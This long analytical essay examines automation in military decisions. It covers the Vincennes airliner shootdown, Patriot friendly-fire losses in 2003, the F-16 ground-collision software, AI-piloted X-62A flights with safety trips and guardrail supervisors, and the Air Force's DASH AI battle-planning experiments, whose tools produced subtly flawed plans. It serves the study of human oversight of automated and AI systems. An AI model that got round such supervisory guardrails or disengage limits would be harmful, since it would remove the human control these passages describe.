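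The airliner's silence was weak evidence that it was hostile. Its pilots were busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres, and the investigators thought they were probably not listening to the international distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, whereas the last confirmed Iranian air force attack on a ship had taken place five months earlier. An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas during a gun battle was more suspicious than an average flight, but labelling everything that took off from Iran "assumed enemy" took no account of this ordinary traffic.

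The crew of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, watched the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's operators thought it was an Iranian pilgrim flight and said they had reported this, but the officer concerned did not remember hearing it. The captain judged the aircraft no threat to the *Sides*, partly because it was not going to pass close enough. The *Sides* was not fighting gunboats or lying in the aircraft's path, so the comparison with the *Vincennes* is imperfect, but it shows that a crew under less pressure could interpret the radar picture differently.

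The recordings mattered afterwards because memory was unreliable. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at or before the time of firing. The airliner passed through that altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying faster than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour. Anyone who judged Aegis by the crew's first account would have wrongly blamed it for an error.

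### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot batteries protect troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Their computers classify what the radar detects by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF query. The classes include ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions and so threaten the battery itself.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of operating the system. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, Patriot fires by itself with the operator on the loop. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thought the automatic mode's main defect was its all-or-nothing character, which gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

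Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little harmless traffic at that height, and a missed warhead could destroy a city, so automatic fire was the better choice under the expected-loss formula. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the army introduced it in the 1980s, it advised against using the automatic mode.

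In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched the Patriot system to automatic mode. The army came away very confident in the system, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the effects of automation on operators, but could not persuade the army's system and training developers to be more cautious. The army then staffed its Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training.

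### Three incidents in Iraq

#### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's flight path as it began its descent matched Patriot's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile. Engineers had made those rules broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world. The board of inquiry thought the rules should have been tailored to the much narrower threat from Iraq.

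The aircraft appeared on the battery's display as a missile coming straight at the crew. They sent an IFF query and received no answer, because the aircraft's transponder had a fault that its pilot and navigator probably could not see. The crew could not try a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the air traffic. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters.

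The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting was the easiest way to check the classification, though it would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising typical threats and neglected false alarms. A person still gave the order to launch, and did so within the rules of engagement, but the software's classification had largely determined the decision.

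#### The F-16

Soon afterwards, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US F-16 fighter, and the pilot, who took the battery for an enemy missile site, attacked its radar. Fox News reported the incident from a summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Patriot did not fire, but the mistaken track was enough to endanger the battery's crew. The incident also shows how one false identification can cause another when both sides have only seconds to protect themselves.

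#### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he returned to his aircraft carrier, according to The Register (2004). By then, commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look.

Hawley describes how the precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile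 and found the F/A-18.

An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the army had taught them to do. The arrangement also invited mistakes because it combined getting ready and opening fire, which people normally treat as separate decisions. The officer at headquarters believed that a person would still have to approve the shot, but the batteries were set to fire unless a person stopped them.

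### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

According to the Defense Science Board, the same batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the interceptions were clear successes, the ninth was probably one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Including the Tornado and the F/A-18, two of the eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

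Patriot rarely misclassified friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, and Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The error rate per radar observation was lower still, because some 60 batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. But there were about 4,600 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate meant that a substantial share of Patriot's engagements were mistaken.

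In the next table, only the amount of friendly traffic changes. The false-engagement rate stays at one in 20,500 friendly flights, and the system is assumed to engage every real missile.

| Friendly flights per enemy missile | Share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 4,600 | 18% |
| 20,500 | 50% |

Designers planning for a heavy missile attack could reasonably expect results like those in the first two rows. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited such an attack but were a poor match for Iraq in 2003.

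By the same arithmetic, an unanswered IFF query should have counted for less than it did. Suppose that one friendly flight in 100 has a dead transponder and that a missile never replies. There would then be 46 silent friendly aircraft for every missile, so a silent object would have only about a 2 per cent chance of being a missile. The flight path would have to be 46 times as common among missiles as among silent friendly aircraft to make the chances even. The true failure rate may have been higher, which would make silence even weaker evidence. The Board reported that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises.

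Two mistakes are too few to establish a rate. If every engagement had carried the same independent risk of being a mistake, two out of eleven would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The risk also changed over time, because commanders changed their procedures after the first shootdown. The count excludes near misses, such as one described in an account quoted by The Register, in which a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

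A force would have struggled to discover the problem by testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system shoots down no more than one friendly flight in 20,500, testers would need about 61,000 representative flights without a mistake, roughly 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the whole war. Simulation can supply that many flights, but they are representative only if somebody thinks to include faulty transponders, missing codes and interference between radars. Testing for those individual weaknesses would have cost much less than measuring the overall rate.

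Patriot engaged ten objects that it had classified as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile in these accounts killed the crew of the Tornado. The nine interceptions therefore support automatic fire at ballistic missiles, where a crew has little time to contribute. They do not support the same trust in the anti-radiation classification, where the crew had a minute to decide and the threat from Iraq was much narrower than the software's rules assumed.

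### Why the crews believed the machine

Experiments have measured automation bias directly, but the inquiries suggest how it arose in these units. Hawley blames the army for trusting Patriot without question and for training operators through set drills. The drills prepared crews for certification but taught them little about when the software was likely to be wrong. Operators who see only correct classifications in training have little reason to doubt later ones.

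Operators also had little to do most of the time. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what the computer has done and find contrary evidence. Hawley thinks people are bad at this kind of supervision, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

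This complicates the contrast with the *Vincennes*. Although Rogers did not trust his computer too much, he trusted his adviser, who trusted the operators and said afterwards that he had had "no reason to doubt them". The Patriot crews gave the same kind of trust to software. In each case, the person with authority received a conclusion ("F-14", "anti-radiation missile") instead of the evidence behind it. Replacing the operators on the *Vincennes* with a reliable classifier would have removed one source of error, but Rogers would still have needed a way to notice when it was wrong.

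### What changed afterwards

After the loss of Flight 655, Fogarty recommended that the navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and making the IFF query follow the selected aircraft. He also proposed exercises in which some approaching target drones would imitate airliners. Crowe wanted the displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction to assume that every aircraft from Iran was an enemy. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, and that nobody would face disciplinary action.

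Most of these measures would help people use information the machine already had. The Defense Science Board recommended changing Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control. It also recommended repairing the IFF system, improving the sharing of radar data and creating protected corridors for returning aircraft. The British recommendations, which the Ministry of Defence was carrying out in 2004, included an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. With such a check, the Tornado's crew might have learned of the fault in time to follow the procedures for returning without IFF.

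The most drastic change came immediately after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another false engagement much less likely, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for units to get permission. The rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

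Hawley credits the army with accepting that the system can be wrong. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and it kept moving people out of the job before they became truly proficient. Crews in later tests still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. The displays also changed slowly. *Raytheon’s new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less ‘Pong’* (Defense News, 2018) described a redesign that would give operators their first new visual control system in decades.

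### Friendly-fire losses since 2024

In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg*, which carries Aegis as the *Vincennes* did, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea during fighting with Yemen's Houthis. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the navy's command investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the error. The British board and Hawley had identified similar causes in the Patriot units two decades earlier. The findings also suggest that the crew's readiness had declined well before the five minutes in which it made the mistake, when there was still plenty of time to restore it.

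In the first weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three US F-15s, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). On 4 December, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. Two days later, Central Command preliminarily assessed the cause as "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area. It was still unclear whether anything had hit the F-16. The Pentagon has avoided the term "friendly fire" (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*), but *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts the F-16 among four American fighters lost that way.

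The full investigation into the F-16 is still under way. Central Command said in a preliminary statement that an aircraft targeted the F-16, but did not explain how that aircraft's crew or systems identified it. The four losses are therefore not yet evidence for or against automation. Comparing them with 2003 would also require the number of engagements and friendly flights.

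## Fighter aircraft that take control from the pilot

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry software, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It is only indirect evidence about command decisions, because it flies one aircraft for a few seconds and does not command forces or choose targets. But the air force gave it this authority because no person could act in time, and researchers then spent years asking pilots whether they trusted it.

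The system is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), warnings were not enough because they were prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot could not respond, and a conscious one might misread the warning or fly the wrong manoeuvre.

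AOPA, an American pilots' association, describes a 2016 training flight on which a student blacked out while pulling 8 G, or eight times the force of gravity. The student's F-16 went into an upside-down, 55-degree dive at full power. The instructor recognized the problem and shouted over the radio to recover, but the student could not hear, and the instructor could not move the student's controls. The software pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

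### Why the software waits

Auto-GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow through a recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The FAA VAIL project's explanation of this kind of software describes a safety margin of a couple of hundred feet, which allows for errors in the map and for the altitude the aircraft loses while the computers respond. If the predicted path dips below the terrain plus the margin, the software checks itself for faults and, if it finds none, takes over. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G and returns control to the pilot.

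The software takes control about 1.5 seconds before a recovery becomes impossible, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. That figure came from tests in which pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. Earlier designers had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because a steep, fast dive takes more room to pull out of than a shallow one. Popular Science reports that in two rescues in 2020, the software took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet.

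The designers required Auto-GCAS first to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but pilots can switch it off, and it protects nobody when it is off. The FAA VAIL project explains that if the software cannot confirm that there is a danger, or that acting would make things safer, it does nothing.

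Waiting also gives the software better evidence that a pilot is in trouble. In an invented example, pilots make 10,000 steep descents, and in one of them the pilot is unconscious. Software that stepped in with ten seconds left might interrupt all 10,000. If it waits until 1.5 seconds remain, and all but two of the conscious pilots have pulled up by then, it intervenes three times, including the one rescue. A pilot's failure to pull up is therefore much stronger evidence of trouble at 1.5 seconds than at ten. The delay does little harm because the aircraft still clears the ground, whereas the air-defence battery in the earlier example loses its second shot by waiting.

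### The record since 2014

AFRL credits Auto-GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, but doesn't date the count. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center also credits the software with three saves involving F-22 fighters, which use a different version. Lockheed Martin counts only one of the three as definite.

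The software cannot prevent every such crash. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds that had happened in the past. In development tests that ended in 2010, the U.S. Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, which suggests that fewer than about one pull-up in 550 would fail under similar conditions. According to the FAA VAIL project, the F-16 has had no accidents of this type since the system entered service.

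Less is known about unwanted activations. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, writes that when his field study began in 2015, people knew little about how the system behaved outside testing. Pilots reported many errors in the first year and a new kind of nuisance activation in the second. By the third year, engineers had a fix on the way. In April 2026, the air force was still working to expand and upgrade the system (Teichmann, 2026, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*).

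### What changed the pilots' minds

The first trust study ran from 2012 to 2014, before Auto-GCAS entered service. Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with the system. Eleven of them drew graphs of how their trust had changed relative to what they thought the system could do. Most had started by trusting it too little, and with experience their trust rose to slightly below the calibrated level. Most pilots said they would accept a system that did the whole job and told them afterwards, although the researchers had expected them to dislike giving up control.

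Lyons and colleagues found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to these pilots. It also helped that the recovery resembled the one pilots learn in training, and that two arrowheads on the display moved together as the takeover approached. But the test pilots had helped develop the system, so they may have viewed it more favourably than other pilots would.

The laboratory then studied ordinary F-16 pilots. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year, and Lyons later summarised all three years. The activation rate in the table appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery.

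| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, many pilots knew little about the system, and some units flew with it switched off. Opinion improved in the second year, after pilots saw a video of the software saving a student. By the third year, the system was part of the training curriculum and pilots found it understandable. Instructors had also taught them to start the recovery manoeuvre deliberately, using a related function, so more of them knew how it felt.

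The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the video from that of training or better software. One filmed rescue is much weaker evidence of reliability than 1,670 test recoveries, though it apparently persuaded more pilots. The US Army's confidence in Patriot after 1991 was also based on well-known successes, and it proved excessive. The F-16 pilots had better reason to trust their software, because it had done the same task in both the tests and the rescues.

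Trust can also change how pilots fly. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto-GCAS would alter their flying, and one described being more comfortable at lower altitudes. Some worried that pilots would use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they could get. If enough did, the extra risk could offset some of the benefit.

### A learned pilot with a person in reserve

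In the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments, an AI agent flies the aircraft and a person takes over when something goes wrong. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used the aircraft in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the agents were first uploaded in early December 2022. There were 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

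The programme ended that series with the first real dogfights between an AI-controlled fighter and one with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to an official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips" that protected the aircraft whether or not the AI was right. Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged for the new tests. It monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that every test was therefore no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

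The safety pilots could also disengage the AI with a switch, which Kohler reports they never had to use in the dogfights. This does not show how often the automatic trips disengaged it. Kohler's account is evidence that the AI could dogfight safely within the limits, but it gives no score, so it is not evidence that the AI fought better than a person.

Supervising an AI pilot requires sustained attention, and Hawley, who studied Patriot crews, thought people were bad at sustaining it. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, an ACE-funded study, Smith and Schnell found that a system for calibrating pilots' attention improved their performance, raised their trust and reduced their mental workload.

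*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from May 2025, pointed out that the X-62A work had not included real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The air force began to address the lack of real-world sensors in April 2026, when AI agents used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The article does not report how many attempts failed, so the success rate cannot be calculated from it. It also mentions no jamming or decoys.

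The X-62A's next upgrade will add a radar and more computing power. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reported in October that the air force had received more than 30 proposals for X-62A tests in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and had planned to choose three. Safety pilots will remain aboard. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI agents had also begun flying F-16s from the standard fleet, with pilots aboard who can switch the AI off. The agency's programme manager said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far to trust it.

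### What learning makes harder to verify

A reviewer can state the main rule of Auto-GCAS in one sentence and check the map, the prediction and the recovery manoeuvre separately, but a learned agent contains no such rule. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network flies a simulated aircraft over a great many attempts, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise its score. An air force test squadron flew agents trained this way on an XQ-58A drone. Its presentation, 40th FLTS (2024), describes the agents' outputs as commands for roll, throttle and how hard to pull. The squadron listed the difficulty of explaining the agents among its safety considerations.

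Testers therefore have to judge the agent mainly by its behaviour, most of which they can observe only in simulation. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin used billions of simulated missions to train the AI for a missile-evasion test on the X-62A. An agent may learn a manoeuvre that works only because the simulator models some detail of the airflow incorrectly. The missile-evasion project also tested software to monitor how closely the agents' real flights matched their simulated performance.

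Frequent changes add to the problem. During the ACE flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software, and Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that they retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight to fly the next morning. Retraining a network can alter its responses in situations that nobody meant to change, whereas an engineer who increases the safety margin in Auto-GCAS knows that it will pull up earlier. Because the software changed between the 21 flights, a safe flight on Monday was weaker evidence about Tuesday's software than it would have been for a fixed program.

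One way round this is to verify a simpler program that supervises the agent. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one that needs a model of the aircraft, a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight, and a number h that measures the margin to a limit. The program simulates the backup manoeuvre for the next few seconds, finds the smallest margin along the way, and checks that the aircraft would end in a condition it can safely maintain. It then blends two commands, which in the simplest form means:

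Command flown = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command

While the margin is large, λ is 0 and the pilot or AI has full control. As the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1. Suppose the lowest permitted altitude is 5,000 feet. If the lowest point of the simulated recovery would be 9,000 feet, the program leaves the command unchanged. If it would be 5,050 feet, the backup manoeuvre takes over almost completely.

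Singletary and colleagues tested the program on the X-62A in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot gave commands that would have broken limits on altitude, location and G-force, sometimes deliberately, and the program enforced the limits every time. It could supervise an AI in the same way, because it works regardless of how the command was produced. However, it can enforce only limits that somebody can express as h. That is easy for altitude, but nobody has an equivalent measure of whether an aircraft is hostile or an attack is worth its consequences.

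### Where command decisions differ

Auto-GCAS responds when a pilot cannot, and it saves lives, so it has improved both the speed and the quality of the response. Much of this is because the task is narrow. The software only has to detect whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and it has one response. A commander faces an enemy who, unlike terrain, moves, hides and learns.

The pilot and the air force also agree on the goal. They might differ over how many unwanted pull-ups to accept for each rescue, but the designers could settle that by asking pilots and measuring their comfort. Designers cannot settle the equivalent question in air defence by testing. Errors are also easier to measure, because engineers can usually calculate from the recorded flight path whether the aircraft would have crashed. Nobody could make a similar check after an attack on the patrol boats in the earlier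 example.

A conscious pilot can switch Auto-GCAS off. This override is mainly useful against false alarms, and it works partly because an unnecessary pull-up usually just loses a few seconds and interrupts a manoeuvre. A commander can also switch off an air-defence battery after a false engagement, but that does not undo the loss of an aircraft it has already shot down.

Automatic fire at ballistic missiles comes closest to meeting these conditions. The task is fairly narrow, almost everyone on the defending side wants the missile stopped, and the result is soon visible, although the enemy can adapt and a mistaken launch can kill people. Deciding which town to defend or whether to retaliate is a broader task with no agreed goal, and errors may never be measurable. In such cases, a commander can override the machine's choice only until the order takes effect.

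## The US Air Force experiments on AI battle planning

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), that compared people and AI tools at parts of planning an attack. The tools had no authority to make decisions. Planning an attack is a broader task than pulling an aircraft out of a dive but narrower than deciding whether to go to war. Planners must work out which aircraft could reach the target, with which weapons and what support, and experts can usually tell whether the resulting plan would work. The AI tools were much faster than the people in all three experiments, and in the third, a much larger share of the best tool's plans were workable than of the people's.

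The experiments follow a model of command and control that the air force developed in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides the process into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, the direction of forces during an operation. Each decision feeds into the next. DASH-1 covered "perceive actionable entity", which means deciding what a force can and should do about an object it has found. DASH-2 covered choosing a weapon system, and DASH-3 covered building a full course of action around that choice.

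All three took place at an unclassified air force site in Las Vegas, which made it easier for companies and allies to take part. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, says the organisers put battle managers under stress while programmers watch. The programmers then try to build software that takes over some of the mental work.

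### DASH-1

In April 2025, four companies and a team of air force programmers built tools for American and Canadian air battle managers. The software had to recommend actions that were possible, permissible and desirable, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying an object. The battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that people working with the software made decisions in a seventh of the time, on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error", said Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team at the time.

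The battle managers used the software after practising on similar problems without it, so practice may account for some of the gain. The organisers could have checked this by having half the crews start with the software. Cannon's figures also come from different comparisons, since the seven-fold gain in speed is for people using the software and the error figure is for the software alone. The air force has not published an error rate for crews using the software, so it is unclear how many of its mistakes they would catch when deciding seven times as fast.

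### Two accounts of DASH-2

In July 2025, six companies and a military team built tools to choose the best available weapon system for destroying a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was about as accurate as they were. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

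Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, gave reporters a more cautious account that September. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. But the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left the programmers no time to build in checks.

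The two accounts are compatible because people's plans also contain errors, so accuracy "on par" with theirs does not mean that nearly all the AI's plans were right. The Department of War gives a validity rate of 70 per cent for one tool. If people and software both achieved that rate, about one of the three human plans and three of the AI's ten would be flawed. The official account emphasises the rate, while Claude was referring to the flawed plans that somebody has to find. At 6,000 solutions an hour, a 30 per cent error rate would produce 1,800 flawed solutions an hour.

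The speed figures differ more. Breaking Defense calculated from Claude's numbers that the AI produced plans about 400 times as fast as the staff, far more than the 30-fold increase in options. Ten plans in eight seconds would be 4,500 an hour, roughly in line with the 6,000 solutions. The 30-fold figure therefore probably covers something narrower, perhaps the options put forward by crews working with the software.

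The Department of War adds that one change to the algorithm would have raised the 70 per cent tool's score to more than 90 per cent. It is encouraging that programmers could have corrected most of the errors at once, but this also suggests that the errors had a common cause, which makes a long list of options less valuable than it looks. Ten plans that each had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing would all fail about six times in a million, but if the software ignores cloud and favours infrared weapons, all ten can fail on the same cloudy day.

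### DASH-3 and the 97 per cent

In September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators worked with tools from six companies and a military team. This time they had to produce complete courses of action. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, surveillance, cyber support and suppression of air defences. Other problems included moving aircraft away from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled navy ship.

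Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them scored 97 per cent. Ohlund also described the tools as up to 90 per cent faster, which would mean about two minutes. The published times therefore differ slightly, but both are much shorter than 19 minutes.

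Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the operators' normal training and gave them an hour. Most of the operators knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, although the group also included senior people. The operators had to use unclassified approximations of the networks and weapons data they normally work with. The 48 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced crew would do on a familiar task with its own equipment.

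The problems were new to the software too. People and AI received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets showing how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Under pressure, the people often forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best tools retained all of it. Much of the software's advantage may have come from memory rather than tactical judgement. A crew with a well-organised, searchable version of the briefing might have narrowed the gap, but the air force has reported no such comparison.

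The company with the winning tool had in effect made such a version for its software. Its programmers standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The tool's time of less than a minute apparently excludes this work. If the preparation took eight hours (an invented figure) and the tool solved 20 problems, the preparation would add 24 minutes to each, more than the people's whole planning time. Over 480 problems, it would add one minute to each. In a war, the time added would depend on how often the weapons data and the commander's guidance changed, and on whether people who could convert them were available.

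The air force also published only the best tool's score, and compared it with an overall figure for the human plans. Picking the best tool after seeing the scores exaggerates how good it is. Suppose that six tools each submit 30 plans, and that in the long run 85 per cent of every tool's plans are viable. The top score will average about 93 per cent, and about one time in four it will be at least 97 per cent (29 viable plans out of 30). Such luck cannot plausibly explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but the top-scoring tool may be less reliable than its score suggests, and the other tools may have done much worse.

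The score also does not show that the programmers had fixed the weakness Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund reported that the team observed no hallucinations, or cases in which an AI invents facts or gives irrelevant answers. A plan without hallucinations can still be unsound, because a tool can choose a real weapon and describe it accurately but send it into cloud.

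DASH-3 provides error rates for people and software on the same unfamiliar problems, which the argument about unfamiliar situations had lacked. The people did worse, which opponents of delegation would not expect. But these problems were unfamiliar only to the operators, and the briefing contained much of the information needed to solve them. The experiment tested how well people and software use new information under time pressure. Opponents worry more about cases where nobody has written down the relevant information or where an enemy has planted false information.

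A plan can also be viable but still need improvement to be effective. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores reflect reviewers' opinions of whether the plans could work, not how well they would have served the commander. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator who began as a sceptic, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

Nearly all the public evidence about DASH comes from air force press releases and interviews with officers who run the programme or took part in it. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an air force research unit, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH-2, but no technical report on the results appears to be public. To judge the DASH-3 results, readers would most need to know how many plans the reviewers scored, what score each tool received, and whether the reviewers knew which plans came from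 software.

### How checking uses up the time saved

Claude concluded that a person would have to check the AI's plans "for the foreseeable future". The published speeds leave out the time this takes. Suppose that the software produces a batch of plans in time g. An officer checks them one after another, spending time c on each, and stops at the first viable one. If a share v of the plans is viable, the officer will check 1/v of them on average, so:

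Expected time to a verified plan = g + c / v

In the following table, generation takes eight seconds, as in DASH-2, and each check takes an assumed four minutes. The middle column assumes that checks are always right. The last column assumes that the officer misses the problem in one flawed plan out of five.

| Share of plans that are viable | Expected time to a verified plan | Share of accepted plans that are flawed, with imperfect checks |
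|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.1 minutes | 17% |
| 70% | 5.8 minutes | 8% |
| 97% | 4.3 minutes | 0.6% |

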